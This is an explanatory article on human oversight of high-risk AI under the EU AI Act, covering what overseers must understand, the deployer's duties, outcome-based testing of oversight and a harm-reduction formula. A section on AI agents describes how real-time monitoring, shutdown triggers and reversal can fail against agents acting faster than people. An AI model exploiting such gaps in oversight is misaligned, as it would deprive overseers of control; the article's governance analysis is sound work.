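# Human oversight of AI as a legal duty: what the overseer must understand, and when built-in safety can replace supervision

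## What the law requires of human oversight

Human oversight means that people can monitor an AI system in use, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The European Union legally requires it for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. This requirement is set out mainly in Article 14 of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and that the EU amended in July 2026.

A company might use AI in both a factory and an office. In the factory, a robot arm lifts parts out of a press. An AI system reads the camera images and slows the arm when someone comes close, and an operator watches from a control panel. In the office, an AI tool ranks job applications, and a recruiter looks through the ranking before inviting anyone to an interview. The operator and the recruiter are both overseers, meaning the company has assigned them oversight of the system. What must they know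 about the system, and what must they be able to do to it?

### Who owes the duty, and for which systems

The Act splits the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. So the software company that sells the ranking tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own hiring is both. According to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), it makes sense to name the provider because some oversight measures have to be built into the product's design, and only the provider can do that.

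A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Mondaq, a legal news site, summarises the areas listed in Annex III to the Act as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The ranking tool falls under employment.

The other route runs through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU legislation in Annex I, and if that legislation calls for a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, rewrote the definition of a safety component. It is now a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them.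 The camera system that slows the arm fits. Software that merely makes the arm work faster has no safety function, though it would still count if its failure put people in danger. (Robots come under all this only indirectly, since the same amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write matching ones into the Machinery Regulation.)

A tool that ranks job candidates remains high-risk even when a recruiter oversees it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission takes the position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted by LexBlog). It reasons that a person at the end of the process cannot change the purpose the provider intends for the system. A system can also be high-risk without making the decision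 itself, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes. A provider may still be able to use Article 6(3), which exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk under certain conditions, but it must document its assessment first. The Commission's position seems right. The Act requires a provider to supply oversight because its system is high-risk, so it would be odd if meeting that duty removed it.

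### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, so neither a company nor another program can be the overseer. The duty depends heavily on the word "effectively", which the article does not define.

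Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters "in particular" where such risks persist although the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. The overseer therefore deals largely with this residual risk. The idea predates the Act. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 treated oversight as one component among several and, on Griesel and Matschak's reading, was willing to let intensive testing make up for weaker supervision.

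Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop button on the robot's control panel. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read every tenth rejected application in full. It may use either type or both. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two more examples of built-in measures: operational constraints that the system cannot override, and mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene.

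Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter might need to know that the tool scores people with career breaks unreliably, and the operator that the camera loses sight of anyone behind a stack of pallets.
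- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this as the possible tendency to rely automatically on a system's output, or to rely on it too much. The text singles out systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide, as the ranking tool does.
- (c) Correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. A score of 62 is of little use to a recruiter who cannot tell whether it is a percentile or a probability.
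- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a robot arm at standstill.

Points (a) and (c) concern knowledge, and (d) and (e) concern power over the system. Point (b) concerns the overseer's own mind and covers only awareness. A recruiter who can define automation bias but still accepts every ranking without reading it has the awareness that point (b) describes.

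The European Parliament wanted to require providers to make overseers specifically aware of this risk. Griesel and Matschak trace how the proposal became, in modified form, a general duty to ensure "AI literacy" among a company's own staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf. The July 2026 amendment softened that duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual.

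### The deployer's part

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system, but does not make the provider answerable for whether a particular recruiter actually does. That responsibility falls to the deployer under Article 26(2). As worded in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The negotiating position that the Council of the European Union (2022) adopted listed only the first three, and support was added later.

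Authority is easy to overlook in that list. An operator who is allowed to press the stop button has the ability described in Article 14(4)(e), but arguably still lacks the authority required by Article 26(2) if they have to account to a supervisor for every minute of lost production.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities. It is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. Griesel and Matschak find this freedom hard to reconcile with a high-risk setting, since the Act leaves open how many qualified people a deployer needs and whether it may hand the task to an outside firm.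 They add that the deployer's overseers are at a disadvantage if the provider has chosen the wrong measures or built them badly, and that training cannot remove this dependence on the provider.

### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would have required more understanding from the overseer. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the proposal side by side with the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023.

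| Text | What the overseer must understand | Qualifier | Stop function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | A stop button or similar procedure |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | A halt in a safe state, unless human interference would increase the risks or impair performance |
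| AI Act in force | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "as appropriate and proportionate" | A halt in a safe state, without the exception |

Proportionality was in the text before Parliament took it up. France added it in January 2022, while chairing the Council of member states' governments. The French negotiators explained in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) that they wanted the technical requirements to fall on the provider and to be "not too excessive, depending on the circumstances".

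The lawmakers gave up the word "fully" and so conceded that overseers will work with partial knowledge. Griesel and Matschak think they had little choice, because complete understanding of a partly autonomous system is hardly feasible, if at all. The word "relevant" is a second concession, and perhaps the larger one in practice, because somebody has to decide which limitations matter. The provider will usually decide, since it writes the instructions for use and knows the test results, and an overseer cannot easily ask about a weakness that nobody has mentioned.

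A third change, which has drawn less attention, concerns how quickly the overseer must be able to act. The 2021 proposal required that the overseer be able to monitor the system so that signs of trouble could be "detected and addressed as soon as possible". The final text still refers to detecting and addressing them but omits "as soon as possible". This may not matter much for a hiring tool, but with a robot arm the main difficulty is whether a person can react in time.

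The concession has limits. Griesel and Matschak argue that because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, the demands on oversight must generally stay high, even if "proportionate" allows less in a particular case. What the overseer must understand also hasn't changed since 2021. The overseer has to know the system's capacities and limitations, meaning what it does reliably and where it fails. An overseer can know a good deal about both without knowing how the system computes its output.

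The final text's rule on the stop function is stricter than Parliament wanted. Parliament had proposed an exception for cases in which human interference would make things worse, but negotiators removed it. Griesel and Matschak find the removal hard to understand. They cite medicine, where switching off an automated monitor of vital signs during an operation could kill the patient. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state partly addresses this concern, since a halt that endangers the patient would hardly be safe, but it helps less where there is no safe way to stop.

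### In the loop and on the loop

Article 14 generally does not specify at what point the overseer must be involved. The usual terms for this come from the expert group's 2019 guidelines. A person *in the loop* can intervene "in every decision cycle of the system", according to the definition quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In practice, the term usually means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* monitors the system as it runs and can step in. The expert group's definition of this term also includes intervening while the system is being designed. The group added a human *in command*, who oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. Part of that role remains in Article 14(4)(d), which includes the power not to use the system at all.

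The recruiter is in the loop if they must sign each rejection before it goes out, and on the loop if the tool sends rejections itself and the recruiter reviews the figures every week. The robot operator is almost certainly on the loop, because nobody can approve each of the thousands of movements a robot arm makes in a shift. The experts thought that intervening in every cycle was often neither possible nor desirable.

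An overseer who approves a single rejection has to judge one applicant and one score, but an overseer who monitors many rejections has to know what normal operation looks like in order to notice when the system drifts from it. In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission suggested that some outputs should take effect only after a person had reviewed and validated them. The Act requires such confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

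### When the duties begin

The duty to support AI literacy already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The general starting date was to be 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, in the July amendment. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

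Many systems will have longer than that. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking tool that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without its provider having to comply with Article 14.

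By then companies, regulators and eventually courts will have to decide what "properly understand" and "effectively overseen" mean in practice. There are three views. The first is that overseers must understand the system, because a person who does not know where it fails cannot tell when to overrule it. The second is that oversight should be judged by whether it measurably reduces harm, whatever the overseer knows about how the system works. The third is that safety built into the machine protects people better than a person watching it, so effort spent on the overseer would often do more good if spent on the design.

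## The view that overseers must understand the system

Overseers can recognise an anomaly only if they know how the system normally behaves. Suppose a hiring tool ranks an applicant 150th out of 200, and the recruiter has the authority to invite that person anyway. A recruiter who does not know how the tool usually treats such applicants, or where it tends to go wrong, cannot tell whether the rank is a mistake and so has no reason to overturn it.

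Authority without that knowledge can do harm. Suppose the tool sorts the 200 applicants into "invite" and "reject" and gets 20 of them wrong. A recruiter who cannot tell which 20, but feels obliged to show independence, reverses 20 decisions at random. On average this corrects 2 mistakes and creates 18 new ones, raising the total to 36. Accepting every decision would leave fewer errors, but then the oversight would add nothing.

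Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers could override the algorithm. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports that the advisers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that the system presented its results in a way that made their accuracy hard to judge. The advisers were also overworked, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so the case does not show how much the lack of knowledge mattered on its own.

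### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out where understanding fits among the other things an overseer needs. The group, which includes computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

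- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to know what to do and when. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
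- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. A person supervising driverless cars lacks self-control in this sense if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests suitable weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and still make things worse.

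On this account, understanding is necessary but never sufficient. How much overseers need to understand depends on the task. They may be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of the situation as long as they know enough to achieve their purpose. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings call for different levels of knowledge, but the vagueness makes the condition hard to check in advance. If "enough" means enough to reduce the risk, an employer can hardly tell whether a recruiter knows enough without looking at how the recruiter performs, which is what supporters of outcome-driven oversight already want to measure.

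The first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so a second argument for the view is that it is fairer to the overseer. A recruiter who had no way of knowing that the tool had misjudged an applicant is not morally responsible for the rejection, even if they signed it. If an employer assigns oversight to someone who lacks the knowledge to carry it out, that person mainly serves to take the blame. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and compares the practice with verdicts of "pilot error", which often hide poor training and badly designed controls.

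*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the knowledge condition into steps. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A recruiter's oversight can fail at any of these steps. When the tool can read only half of a CV, it may show no warning, it may put the warning in a grey footnote that nobody sees, or the recruiter may see the warning and take it to mean that the applicant wrote a poor CV. Only the last failure is a lack of understanding in the ordinary sense, and the provider can do more about the other two than any training course can.

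The EDPS advises that training should at least cover the system's capabilities and limitations, how it works in general terms, examples of cases in which it failed, and how to respond to the most common failures. Overseers may also need to know which kinds of mistake matter more. In breast cancer screening, a missed tumour can be fatal, whereas a bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud mostly inconveniences the customer. For specialised tasks such as reading MRI scans, overseers may need expertise in the field as well as training on the system. The EDPS states explicitly that this is practical advice, not legal interpretation.

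The same paper describes a case in which knowledge did not help. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system matched tax records against welfare claims and generated debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power and understanding to reject a notice, at least in theory, but management targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

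### Three depths of understanding

People who agree that overseers must understand a system may still mean quite different things by it. Understanding can have at least three depths:

- Knowing the **purpose and limits** means knowing what the provider built the system for and under which conditions nobody should rely on it.
- Knowing the **error pattern** means knowing which types of case the system gets wrong, in which direction and roughly how often.
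- Knowing the **inner workings** means knowing how the system gets from its input to its output.

The ranking tool shows what each depth adds. Suppose it is built like the screening systems described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Software first extracts the text from each CV and from the job description. A model then turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The tool scores each applicant by how similar the two vectors are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then ranks the applicants by score, and the recruiter decides whom to invite.

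One applicant has sent a CV in Polish, but the provider tested the tool only on CVs in English and German. A recruiter who knows the tool's purpose and limits will ignore its score and read the CV, or find a colleague who reads Polish.

Another applicant has twelve years of relevant experience and a three-year career break, and scores 41 out of 100. The CV falls within the tool's intended use, so knowing the tool's purpose and limits gives the recruiter no reason to doubt the score. A recruiter who knows the tool's error pattern, including that it marks down people with career breaks, does have a reason. Knowing the pattern also helps the recruiter choose which files to read closely. If 30 of the 200 applicants have had a career break and 12 of the tool's 20 mistakes are among them, the recruiter could catch up to 12 mistakes by reading those 30 files. Thirty files chosen at random would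 contain 3 mistakes on average.

A third applicant scores 94 with a CV that repeats the job advertisement almost sentence by sentence. The provider never tested for this, so it isn't on any list of known errors. A recruiter who understands how the system works knows that the score measures how closely the CV matches the advertisement, and can work out that copying will raise it.

But once somebody has noticed the copying problem, the provider can add it to the instructions and every recruiter can learn it as part of the error pattern. Knowing the system's inner workings is useful mainly for finding failures that nobody has recorded yet. One technician can look for those for a hundred recruiters, so requiring every overseer to have this knowledge makes little sense.

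Gaube and colleagues divide the work along these lines in an example about recorded job interviews. An AI system transcribes the applicants' answers and rates their suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcription less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their rating. The hiring manager gets a warning tool that tracks sound quality and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the rating and judge the applicant independently. A technician watches accuracy and fairness measures across all applicants and can stop the rating module. Compliance officers assess whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. In writing down these roles, Gaube and colleagues also found a risk that responsibility can become so diffuse between the two people formally in charge of oversight that neither acts.

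This division of labour assumes that somebody can inspect how the system works, and often nobody outside the company that made the underlying model can. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine recruitment tools built on another company's large language model. The AI Act requires the model's maker to give the tool's provider only fairly general documentation, and trade secrecy can restrict even that. The fuller technical description goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The provider and the model maker are supposed to arrange for the missing information by written agreement, but the AI Office has not yet published the template contract terms that the Act provides for.

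Opacity is a serious objection to requiring overseers to know a system's inner workings, but a much weaker one to requiring them to know its error pattern, because a provider can find that pattern by testing the system from the outside. It can remove one item at a time from a CV and see whether the score changes, submit invented applicants who differ in a single respect, or compare scores across groups. Punzi and colleagues list tests of this kind as evidence that a provider can collect even for a closed model. But if the model's maker releases an update, the error pattern may change, and the recruiter may go on correcting for a fault that has disappeared while missing a new one.

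Software that explains individual outputs also partly addresses opacity. The EDPS cautions that such explanations tend to clarify routine decisions without showing where the model fails, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Experiments on whether explanations and training improve overseers' decisions have had mixed results.

### Which depth Article 14 requires

The text of Article 14 best supports requiring overseers to know the system's error pattern, because they must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Knowing only its purpose and limits would not enable them to do this. The tool scored the applicant with the career break wrongly even though the case was well within its intended use.

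Article 13, which governs the instructions for use, also supports this view. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that it requires providers to disclose how performance varies between groups of people. This disclosure would serve little purpose if the overseer could ignore it.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment contains a similar idea. When another company takes over as provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system, the amendment expressly requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty applies between providers and gives overseers no rights, but it shows that lawmakers think a provider can know a system's failure modes and pass them on.

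Little in Article 14 supports a general duty to know a system's inner workings. Sterz and colleagues read the article as requiring an understanding of the system's limitations, though not necessarily of all its details. The article comes closest to the inner workings in its point on interpreting the output, which mentions interpretation tools. Such a tool might show the recruiter the smallest change to a CV that would have altered its score. This would partly explain a single result, but not the rest of the mechanism.

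Industry complained that the 2021 proposal demanded the impossible by requiring overseers to "fully understand" the system. If that meant understanding its inner workings, the complaint was right, since even experts find it hard to interpret the billions of parameters in a large language model. The complaint was also partly right about the system's pattern of errors, because no provider can list every failure in advance. But that was not a good reason to avoid telling overseers about the failures that testing has found, and the final wording, "properly" instead of "fully", keeps that obligation.

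Spain's AI supervisory agency appears to ask for more. In its December guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) says that overseers must understand capabilities and limitations "in detail", and that nobody can monitor a system without understanding how it works. Its examples require less. Officials who use an automated system to grant social aid should learn how accurately it predicts social exclusion and whether similar families get similar predictions. Technicians should receive the same information from a technical perspective. The officials essentially need to know the system's error pattern. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the July amendment.

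Proportionality can reduce how much an overseer must know about a system if its mistakes are obvious and easy to reverse, and increase it if they are hard to notice and hard to reverse.

Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) also has a gap because it covers the system's output but does not mention its input. A recruiter may interpret a score correctly without knowing that the tool skips the second column of a two-column CV.

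### AI agents

Knowing an error pattern is useful only if the same types of case recur. This is much less certain with AI agents, which pursue a goal through a long series of actions with little supervision.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Some months later, with improved models and oversight tools, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models would probably do better, but an overseer who had carefully learned the agent's weaknesses in the first office would have been poorly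 prepared for the second.

The paper argues that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. An overseer would have to follow the agent's actions in real time, although agents can act faster than any person and may also interact with other agents. An automatic emergency shutdown works only if somebody has specified its triggers in advance. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none if the agent has already sent the rejection letters or spent the money. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents or models interact, and that such systems may need guardrails set up before deployment.

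This objection is stronger than the one from opacity, because testing from the outside cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of. The overseer's knowledge is still useful, but the objection changes which knowledge is worth having. An overseer who cannot predict what an agent will do can still know what it is able to do, such as which accounts it can open, how much it can spend and which messages it can send without approval. This knowledge of the system's purpose and limits protects people only if somebody has built the limits into the system.

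An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk and so falls under Article 14, but one that runs a vending machine probably does not.

### What other laws expect a reviewer to know

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Real human review takes a decision out of this category, so regulators have had to define what counts as real. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

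Under California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved in September 2025, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

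The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define what the person involved must know, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

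| Law | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Effect of involving such a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Relevant capacities and limitations, and how to interpret the output | Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system | None on classification: the system stays high-risk |
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to be competent, plus all the relevant data | Change the decision | The decision falls outside Article 22 |
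| California regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | The technology falls outside the rules |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified, but involvement must be "meaningful" | The decision is not solely automated |

Of the four sets of rules, the AI Act requires the overseer to know the most, and it is the only one a company cannot avoid by adding a human reviewer. Under the other three, an employer has a reason to present its recruiter as a genuine reviewer whether or not that is true. To address this, the EDPS suggests that deployers treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

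The lower demands elsewhere are partly justified because these laws are written for reviewers who judge every case afresh. For such a reviewer, knowing the job matters more than knowing the tool. A recruiter who has never heard of the career-break problem could pass California's test, because they know what a score of 41 means. But they must also look at the other relevant information, and on reading the CV they may well see that the score is too low. Understanding the system matters most when the overseer cannot check every case and must choose which ones to examine closely, as a recruiter with 200 applications usually must.

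### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, the general knowledge they need to work with AI. The duty has since been softened and no longer requires them to guarantee that level, but they must still consider people's training and experience, the context of use and the people the system affects.

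In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union explains that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and were a particular burden on smaller ones. It also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies regardless of legal duties and sanctions. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of national representatives that advises it must recommend common objectives. The EU bases its argument on suitability and burden, and does not suggest that staff can work safely without AI literacy.

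Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system, including a chatbot that drafts emails. Its softer wording matters less for overseers than it first appears to, because Article 26(2) separately requires employers to choose competent and trained overseers. But Article 26 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 contains the AI Act's only duty concerning what the recruiter knows, and an employer could probably satisfy it with a short general course that doesn't cover the tool's error pattern.

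## The view that oversight should be judged by its results

Supporters of outcome-driven oversight want the law to judge oversight by whether fewer people are harmed with the overseer than without. On this view, whether the overseer can explain how the system works matters little if the arrangement reduces harm, and an arrangement that doesn't is inadequate however much the overseer knows.

The AI Act partly reflects this view. Article 14 sets a result that oversight should achieve, but it does not require anyone to measure whether the risk went down.

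### Green's case for a burden of proof

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and 7 call for human involvement to be "meaningful". None requires an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether people can oversee it.

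Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk assessment tools, but typically to detain defendants whom the tools had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one evaluation, however, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

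This evidence varies in strength. The London figure has a clear benchmark because a match either identifies the right person or doesn't. It is harder to say whether a judge who detains someone against the tool's advice has made a mistake, because people disagree about what counts as an error in such decisions. Results for overseers were somewhat better in a later meta-analysis of human-AI teams, which found that on average the team did better than the person alone, though not better than whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone.

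Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

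In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any. The court named no result that would show whether judges were using their discretion well.

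Green would put the burden of proof on the institution and assume that oversight does not work until somebody produces evidence that it does. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve when they do. Developers would first run quick experiments with laypeople, then experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the justification, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would track overrides, for example to check for racial disparities.

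The evidence could also favour less human involvement. Green thinks an algorithm should mostly decide alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual discretion, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If discretion matters and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without the algorithm.

Green does not rely on results alone, and would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people oversee them. Green also worries that better oversight would only make these uses harder to criticise. A rule based only on outcomes could not account for this objection unless it counted the use itself as a harm.

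The proposal holds up even if Green is too pessimistic about overseers. As Green says, how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question. An agency that relies on the answer is better placed to look for it than the people its decisions affect.

### When an overseer reduces harm

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. An overseer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. These sound like respectable figures, but the number of errors nearly doubles:

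| | System alone | System with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stand | 200 | 80 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 294 |
| Total errors | 200 | 374 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 10 and a wrong override costs 1 | 2,000 | 1,094 |

The overseer corrects 120 errors but makes 294 new ones, because 9,800 of the decisions were already correct. The last row shows that the overseer may still be worth having. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the total harm falls by almost half. The break-even ratio is 2.45 (294 divided by 120), below which the overseer adds to the total harm.

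The general condition needs four quantities. Let *p* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches, *f* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns, and *r* the cost of a missed error relative to a wrong override. The overseer reduces harm if

*p* × *c* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

The left side is the harm the overseer prevents per decision, and the right side is the harm the overseer adds. A fuller version would also include the burdens of oversight, such as wages and delay, on the right.

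Overseers therefore become harder to justify as systems improve. If the same overseer checks a system that errs in only 0.5% of cases, the break-even ratio rises from 2.45 to 9.95. Green also notes that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask people to check the predictions.

Wrong overrides can also outweigh the benefit of catching errors. An overseer who caught all 200 errors but overturned 3% of the correct decisions would leave 294 errors, more than the system made alone. Cutting wrong overrides to 1%, with the catch rate still at 60%, would leave 178 errors. A course that only makes recruiters more suspicious will probably raise both the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides, and could easily do more harm than good.

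Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, criticise the AI Act for requiring "accuracy" of systems, since a fraud detector that never reports fraud is 99% accurate if 1% of payments are fraudulent. Similarly, an overseer who approves everything in the example above is right 98% of the time. One who catches 60% of the errors is right only about 96% of the time, but is far more useful if missing an error is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct output.

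Choosing *r* requires a value judgement. The choice is fairly easy for the robot arm, where an unnecessary stop delays production by a few minutes, while a missed hazard may mean someone loses a hand. With the hiring tool, the employer pays for an interview with an unsuitable applicant, but a wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant. An employer would probably choose a lower ratio than the applicants would. A law that judged oversight by its results would have to specify whose losses count.

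### Testing overseers

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine asked lawmakers to require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The article argued that if a system showed biases that overseers could not prevent, nobody should put it into use in that form. It drew on an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Article 14 as adopted does not require such trials.

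A trial of the hiring tool might randomly split 2,000 past applications into two groups. The tool would decide the first group alone and the second with a recruiter. A panel that had seen neither set of decisions would assess the same applications, and decisions that differed from the panel's would count as wrong.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an empirical test. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had suitable training, and that there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways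 of explaining a score.

A checklist is easy to apply, but relying on one means assuming that its items produce effective oversight. A recruiter who has taken the training course and still accepts every ranking the AI system produces would pass. Empirical tests need people trained in psychology or a similar field, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues warn, though, that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

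One solution they consider is to add an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. This seems the wrong trigger, since ineffective oversight can still get a clear pass on a checklist. It would make more sense to require tests wherever a missed error would be very harmful or hard to reverse.

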